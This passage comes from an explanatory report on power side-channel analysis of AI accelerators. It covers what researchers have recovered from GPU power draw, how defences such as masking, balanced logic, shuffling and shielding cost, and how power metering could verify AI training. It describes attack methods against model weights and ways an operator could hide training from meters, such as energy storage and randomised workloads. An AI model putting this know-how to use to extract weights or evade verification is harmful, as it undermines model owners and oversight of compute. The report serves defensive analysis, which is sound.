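Mixture-of-experts models offer another partial view, because their choice of experts depends on the text. Gargiulo and Kulp cite two papers in which researchers reconstructed users' text from these choices. One is titled *Expert selections in MoE models reveal (almost) as much as text*. An observer who knew the choices for every token, in order, would have something close to a transcript.

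In the A100 experiment, Fu and colleagues used the card's power to estimate only four totals for each person, rather than a sequence of the model's choices. Each total measured how far the model's choices differed from those in a reference conversation. The estimates correlated with the true totals at 0.69 to 0.89. This is the closest anyone has publicly come to observing a language model's internal decisions through the power of a data-centre chip, and it was enough for a rough guess at a person's age.

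### A smart card, one accelerator and a building

| | Smart card | One accelerator with a probe | Cluster behind a building meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings per second | 100 million | 10 million on an H200 | 2 to 20, in simulation |
| What else is in the reading | Other activity on one small chip | Many parallel calculations, often for many users | Thousands of chips and the building's other equipment |
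| What the observer can predict | One byte's effect, for each of 256 guesses | A weight's effect, if they know the inputs and architecture | The rhythm of a large job |
| What repeats | The key | The weights, but not the activations | The training cycle |
| Best published result | The whole key | Kind of work on an H200; a few weights on smaller GPUs | Most training runs, in simulation |

On the H200 card, one bit accounted for about 5% of the variation at the right moment, but no single value ever has that much effect on a building meter's readings. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that a practical building meter takes about 10 readings a second, a million times slower than the probe on the card. The equipment between the chips and the meter smooths and dilutes the signal further.

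A single accelerator falls between a cryptographic device and a cluster. Researchers have detected training and recognised models on data-centre chips with methods that, like simple power analysis (SPA), identify the operations a chip is running. They have recovered weights only from smaller chips, using methods that, like differential power analysis (DPA), rely on small differences in power use caused by the data.

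### What researchers have shown, and on which chips

The table covers power and electromagnetic measurements, including the power readings that chips report to software. "Smaller chips" include microcontrollers, FPGAs, GPU modules and gaming cards.

| What an observer might learn | Data-centre chip | Smaller chips | Whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Shown, on an H200 (Gargiulo and Kulp; Kimpson) | Shown | Simulated (Kimpson and colleagues) |
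| Architecture | Shown for known public models, on an A40 (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | Shown | Not shown |
| Token counts | Not shown from power | Shown for one to five tokens, on an RTX 4090 (Horvath and colleagues) | Not shown |
| Inputs and outputs | Not shown as text; age estimated on an A100 (Fu and colleagues) | Shown for selected words, on a Raspberry Pi (*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*) | Not shown |
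| Activations | Not shown | Shown for the final layer only, on a Raspberry Pi (*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*) | Not shown |
| Weights | Not shown | Shown for early layers, on GPU modules (Horvath and colleagues) | Not shown |

Some of these entries need qualifying. Gu and colleagues counted tokens on an H100, but from timing, and only for a model that handled one request at a time. The Llama 3.1 training run produced a large power signal in a real data centre, but Meta was describing its own run, and nobody had to identify it from a meter reading. The entries for data-centre chips come from experiments on one card or a few, mostly with models far smaller than frontier models.

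### Two readings of the same record

In 2011 Kocher and colleagues summed up the history of power analysis with an adage they attributed to the US National Security Agency: "Attacks always get better; they never get worse." By then researchers had used power analysis against hundreds of devices, including complex chips whose parallel work made the measurements noisy. Parallel hardware mainly raised the number of traces an attacker needed, though it had once looked like a protection.

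Attacks on neural networks have also moved quickly to harder targets, from microcontrollers in 2019 to a graphics card a metre away in 2026. They have shown that Tensor Cores can leak weights even though they run many operations in parallel.

But attacks recovered less as the chips grew. In 2019 they recovered the weights of small networks, while an attack on the RTX 4090 recovered one of three targeted weights, under favourable assumptions. The adage also fits best when the target stays the same while attacks improve, as with a smart card, whereas frontier models and the chips that run them change every year or so and generally grow.

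Others emphasise that no cluster has been measured, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own simulations. No published work has recovered a weight, an activation or a line of text from the power use of a data-centre chip, let alone from a cluster that serves a frontier model to many users. A developer deciding where to run its models today can reasonably treat this lack of evidence as a major consideration.

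The lack of a published attack is weak evidence that these clusters are safe, because an insider who succeeded would have no reason to publish. The smart card industry could also have said in 1997 that nobody had publicly extracted a key from a card's power use, a year before researchers published a way to do it.

The two views differ most over which obstacles will last. Power analysis has gradually overcome obstacles like noise from parallel work before, so this noise is unlikely to protect weights indefinitely. The changing activations should remain an obstacle for longer, because most appear in only one request and a better statistical method cannot extract more information about a number than the measurement contains. The adage therefore applies more strongly to the theft of weights than to an insider following a model's reasoning as it happens.

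## Defences and their costs

Smart card makers responded to power analysis by redesigning their chips with two kinds of defence. *Hiding* makes the power draw depend less on the data, or adds noise to obscure the dependence. *Masking* lets the power draw depend on the data but randomizes the data. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* sorts the techniques by where engineers apply them. Masking changes the algorithm, balanced logic changes the gates, and noise generators change the circuit.

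### Hiding

Balanced logic, also called dual-rail logic, carries each bit on two wires, one that rises for a 1 and one that rises for a 0. In every clock cycle the circuit resets both wires to 0, then raises exactly one of them, so it charges one wire per cycle whatever the bit is.

Carrying each bit on a balanced pair of wires takes at least twice the wiring and more power. An ordinary wire carrying random bits goes from 0 to 1 in a quarter of all cycles, while one wire in a balanced pair does so in every cycle. The pair therefore uses about four times as much switching power to carry the same bit. An accelerator would also lose the power savings it now gets from repetitive data.

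Two real wires never match exactly, so balancing them leaves some leakage. But if balancing removes 90% of the data-dependent swing in power, the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of 100, and the attacker needs about 100 times as many traces.

Adding noise is less efficient. To get the same factor of 100, a noise generator has to produce fluctuations about ten times as wide as those already present, and the chip has to supply the power for them.

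Shuffling randomises the order of the work. If a chip computes the 16 AES S-boxes one at a time, in a new random order for each encryption, then at any given moment it is handling the attacker's target byte in only 1 of 16 traces. The correlation falls to a sixteenth, so the attack needs 256 times as many traces. An attacker can reduce this to about 16 times as many as without shuffling by adding up the readings from all 16 moments. The sum always includes the target byte, but it has 16 times the noise variance. Random delays similarly move the leaking moment around, and they increase running time.

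Each of these measures multiplies the attacker's work by a roughly fixed factor. Someone who can measure for long enough can still succeed.

### Masking

Masking splits a secret value into random parts called *shares*. In the earlier AES example, the S-box output was 85 (10000101 in binary). To mask it, the chip draws a random byte called the mask, say 3C (00111100), and computes 85 ⊕ 3C = B9 (10111001). From then on it handles B9 and 3C, never 85 itself. In the next encryption it draws a new mask, perhaps 0F, and handles 8A and 0F. Combining the two shares with exclusive-or always gives back 85.

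Neither share reveals anything about the secret on its own. For any secret byte, each of the 256 possible masks gives a different masked byte, so the masked byte is equally likely to be any value. The chip's average power while it handles one share is therefore the same for every secret, and ordinary differential power analysis (DPA) finds no difference between its groups.

The two shares together still leak. Suppose the secret is a single bit and the power depends on the sum of its two shares. If the secret is 0, the shares are both 0 or both 1, so the sum is 0 or 2. If the secret is 1, one share is 0 and the other is 1, so the sum is always 1. The average is 1 in both cases, but the spread differs. An attacker can detect this difference by combining the readings for the two shares, usually by multiplying them.

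Multiplying also combines the noise, which is why masking is so effective on a noisy chip. Write each share as +1 or −1, so that the secret is the product of the shares. If every share leaks with the same SNR and independent noise, the correlation between the secret and the product of the d readings satisfies

ρ² = (SNR / (1 + SNR))^d

where d is the number of shares. With one share this is the formula for an unmasked chip. The rule of thumb n ≈ 28/ρ² then gives the number of traces.

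| Shares | Traces needed at an SNR of 0.1 | Traces needed at an SNR of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | 310 | 2,800 |
| 2 | 3,400 | 290,000 |
| 3 | 37,000 | 29 million |

Each extra share multiplies the number of traces an attacker needs by (1 + SNR)/SNR, so the total grows exponentially with the number of shares. The factor is 101 at an SNR of 0.01 but only 2 at an SNR of 1, so masking adds little protection to a chip with little noise. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) also state in *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* that the growth is exponential provided there is enough noise. They simulated attacks on one masked key byte and found that the readings revealed more about the shares with every trace, while the information about the key could not exceed its 8 bits. A leakage estimate that counts everything the chip reveals about its shares therefore greatly overstates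 the danger to a masked key.

As the number of shares increases, the defender's work grows more slowly than the attacker's. A linear step, such as an exclusive-or with a public value, takes little computation because the chip can process the shares separately. A non-linear step, such as the S-box, multiplies shared values. Multiplying two values with two shares each takes 2 × 2 = 4 partial products, and with three shares each it takes 9, so the work for these steps grows with the square of the number of shares. The chip also needs a steady supply of fresh random numbers, because a mask that never changes is another fixed secret.

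Masking is easy to get wrong. If the chip overwrites one share with the other in the same register, the number of bits that flip equals the Hamming weight of the secret, so a single power reading can leak it again. In the example, B9 and 3C differ in three bit positions, and the secret, 85, has three 1s in binary.

### Protecting a neural network

A designer can mask a weight by addition instead of exclusive-or. Suppose the chip uses 8-bit whole numbers, which wrap around at 256, and the weight is 3. The chip splits it into 200 and 59, which add up to 259, or 3 after wrapping. To multiply by an input of 5, the chip computes 5 × 200 = 1,000, which wraps to 232, and 5 × 59 = 295, which wraps to 39. The two results add up to 271, which wraps to 15, the correct answer. This method takes two multiplications instead of one.

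The activations also need masks to stay secret, which brings the count to four multiplications. Between layers, many networks set negative numbers to zero, but a single share does not reveal whether the full number is negative, so the chip needs a special masked circuit for that step. Additive masking also relies on exact whole-number arithmetic. Many models use floating-point formats, which round their results, so the shares would no longer add up exactly.

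Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu built an early masked design, MaskedNet, in 2020. Its title presents it as the first hardware inference engine to aim at power side-channel protection. On an FPGA, differential power analysis recovered the weights of an unprotected network from 200 traces. The masked version had 2.8 times the latency and took up 2.3 times the area. If both factors carried over to an accelerator, a chip of a given size would do about a sixth as much work in the same time as an unprotected one. Few AI companies would accept that slowdown to stop an attack that nobody has demonstrated on their hardware.

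In 2025 Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no GPU manufacturer offered protection against the power and temperature channels they had used. Horvath and colleagues think masking or shuffling could significantly hinder someone measuring close to the chip, but they did not build or test either. Mohammadi and colleagues write that mixed number formats, varying input sizes and changing schedules make both attacks and robust defences harder to design. They also warn that new kinds of AI chips reach the market before anyone fully understands how they leak information.

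Changing the key regularly is one of the easiest defences for cryptographic devices, but it has no direct equivalent for model weights. Weights come from training, so their owner cannot replace them with fresh random numbers.

### Measures at the host

A host can also restrict who can measure the chips' power use, without changing the chips. After PLATYPUS, Linux reserved Intel's energy counter for privileged users, and Chaudhuri and colleagues propose something similar for GPUs. Ordinary users would see only how busy the chip is and how much memory it uses, and would get a warning if it ran too hot or drew too much power. As with Intel's counter, the host's administrators would keep their access.

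Another suggested defence is for the model's owner to make several variants of the model, by removing some of its weights or training smaller models to imitate it, and for the server to pick one at random for each request. This would make it harder for an observer to infer the model's architecture from the power draw. The owner would have to build, test and store every variant.

NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. Data-centre operators can use telemetry to improve performance. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that engineers found enough spare power capacity to raise a conservative limit of 960 watts per GPU, which improved performance by 2% to 3%. Such tuning depends on detailed power measurements, so a host that gave them up entirely would lose money.

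Horvath and colleagues conclude that metal shielding would stop leakage at a distance, like the leakage they recorded from the RTX 4090, without masking or shuffling. Making shielding work against someone with unrestricted access to the machine is much harder, because they can get past it. Shielding a chip also does nothing about the current in its supply cables.

Rules about physical access can make up for some of this. A host can lock its racks, record who opens them and require two people to be present. These rules work well against power analysis because the measurements take time. An employee working alone would have to leave equipment in place for days, as in BarraCUDA's lab experiments, and keep it hidden from colleagues, cameras and routine sweeps. The rules are cheap compared with redesigning a chip, but they depend on the host's good faith, because if the host is cooperating with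 the attacker, both people at the rack may be involved.

A tenant might also ask for evidence that an accelerator does not leak. The standard ISO/IEC 17825, which Waszkiewicz applied to an AES circuit, covers cryptographic modules. Testers could in principle apply its approach to an accelerator, since Horvath and colleagues have already run similar leakage tests on GPUs. But an unprotected accelerator would almost certainly fail, because its power depends so strongly on its data. A tenant would therefore learn little about today's chips from a pass or fail. They would learn more from how many traces it took to detect the leak, and whether that number rose from one design to the next.

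### Smoothing power for the grid

Some data centres already flatten their power draw for reasons unrelated to secrecy. When thousands of accelerators start and stop together, the swings can endanger the grid and the site's own equipment. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that some new data-centre projects have been rejected because of this instability.

One remedy is software that gives the chips extra work. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes a "gap filling" program that keeps the power draw high when a GPU would otherwise pause. Engineers used it on a very large training cluster. They designed it to use few resources and to back off so that it slows training as little as possible, and a user can switch it on with a single setting. Parshall puts the extra electricity it uses at 10.9% to 11.7% of the GPUs' energy.

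The other remedy leaves the chips' work unchanged. EasyRider is a power supply for a whole rack that makes sudden swings in power draw gradual. When the rack's power drops by 80%, the draw from the grid changes over tens of seconds. The system needs no changes to the software, the model or the GPU's firmware.

No published study appears to have measured how either method affects side-channel leakage, but the effect should depend on where the observer measures. A rack-level supply sits between the chips and the grid, so a probe on the board or a sensor inside the GPU would still pick up the original signal. A meter on the building would pick up little of the training rhythm. As an illustration, a simple filter with a time constant of 10 seconds shrinks a swing that repeats once a second by a factor of about 63, so a 30-megawatt swing would reach the building's meter as roughly half a megawatt.

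Gap filling changes the chip's own power draw mainly during the pauses. While the chip is multiplying weights by activations, its power should depend on the data much as before, so neither method is likely to protect weights or text from someone with a probe. Both partly hide coarser information, such as whether a cluster is training. Parshall finds that filler work, smoothing on the chip and storage in the rack each leave some recognizable features in the load.

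### When a verifier needs the signal

Smoothing removes the coarse signal that some proposals for AI agreements rely on. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four would use devices outside the chips, such as power meters, to check what declared chips are doing, and five would monitor electricity use to find hidden facilities. Two include neither measure.

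Most of the defences in this section would do little to hinder a verifier. Masking and balanced logic hide the values being processed but not the order and timing of the work, and a training step would still end with an update to the weights. The classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp trained uses features that do not depend on overall signal strength, so a uniform rise in power should not affect its results. Restricting telemetry would not affect them either, because the classifier uses the verifier's own probe. Gargiulo and Kulp chose a probe partly because an operator could forge or replay software-reported readings.

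Flattening the power over time is the main threat to verification. Kimpson and colleagues tested this in simulations of a building's meter. When the power equipment removed half of the swing around the frequency of the training cycle, detection barely changed. When it removed 90% to 100% of the swing near one cycle a second, the detector caught only 45% to 63% of training runs. Raising the power during the quiet part of each cycle, much as gap filling does, hid no runs at any level they tried.

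The study's simulations did not include a battery or similar store large enough to cancel the swing in power use. It would discharge while the chips compute and recharge while they communicate, so an outside meter would show a flat line. The operator would pay for the equipment, its wear and the energy lost in each cycle, but training would not slow down. That makes storage more attractive than the other disguises in the study. The most effective of those varied the amount of work in each step at random. It escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of simulated runs, and in a small test, training a model equally well with it took 93% more computation.

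An operator can also install energy storage to help the grid, so a verifier cannot treat it as a sign of cheating. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training to hide it. Either meter could be well away from the chips if the storage serves a whole building or row, but would have to be closer if the storage is inside the racks.

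A verifier that measured power closer to the hardware, with a probe on each GPU's supply cable, would become a new insider with the kind of access that a tenant fears from the host. Refusing that access could lead to a shutdown, because in the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten outline, inspectors would power off hardware wherever verification could not provide assurance.

A slower meter might satisfy both sides. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still worked well on about 39,000 readings a second, and a GPU completes tens of thousands of clock cycles between readings. An agreement could require a sealed meter that never records faster than that. This would make it much harder to recover weights from the verifier's data, though PLATYPUS recovered keys through an even slower counter.
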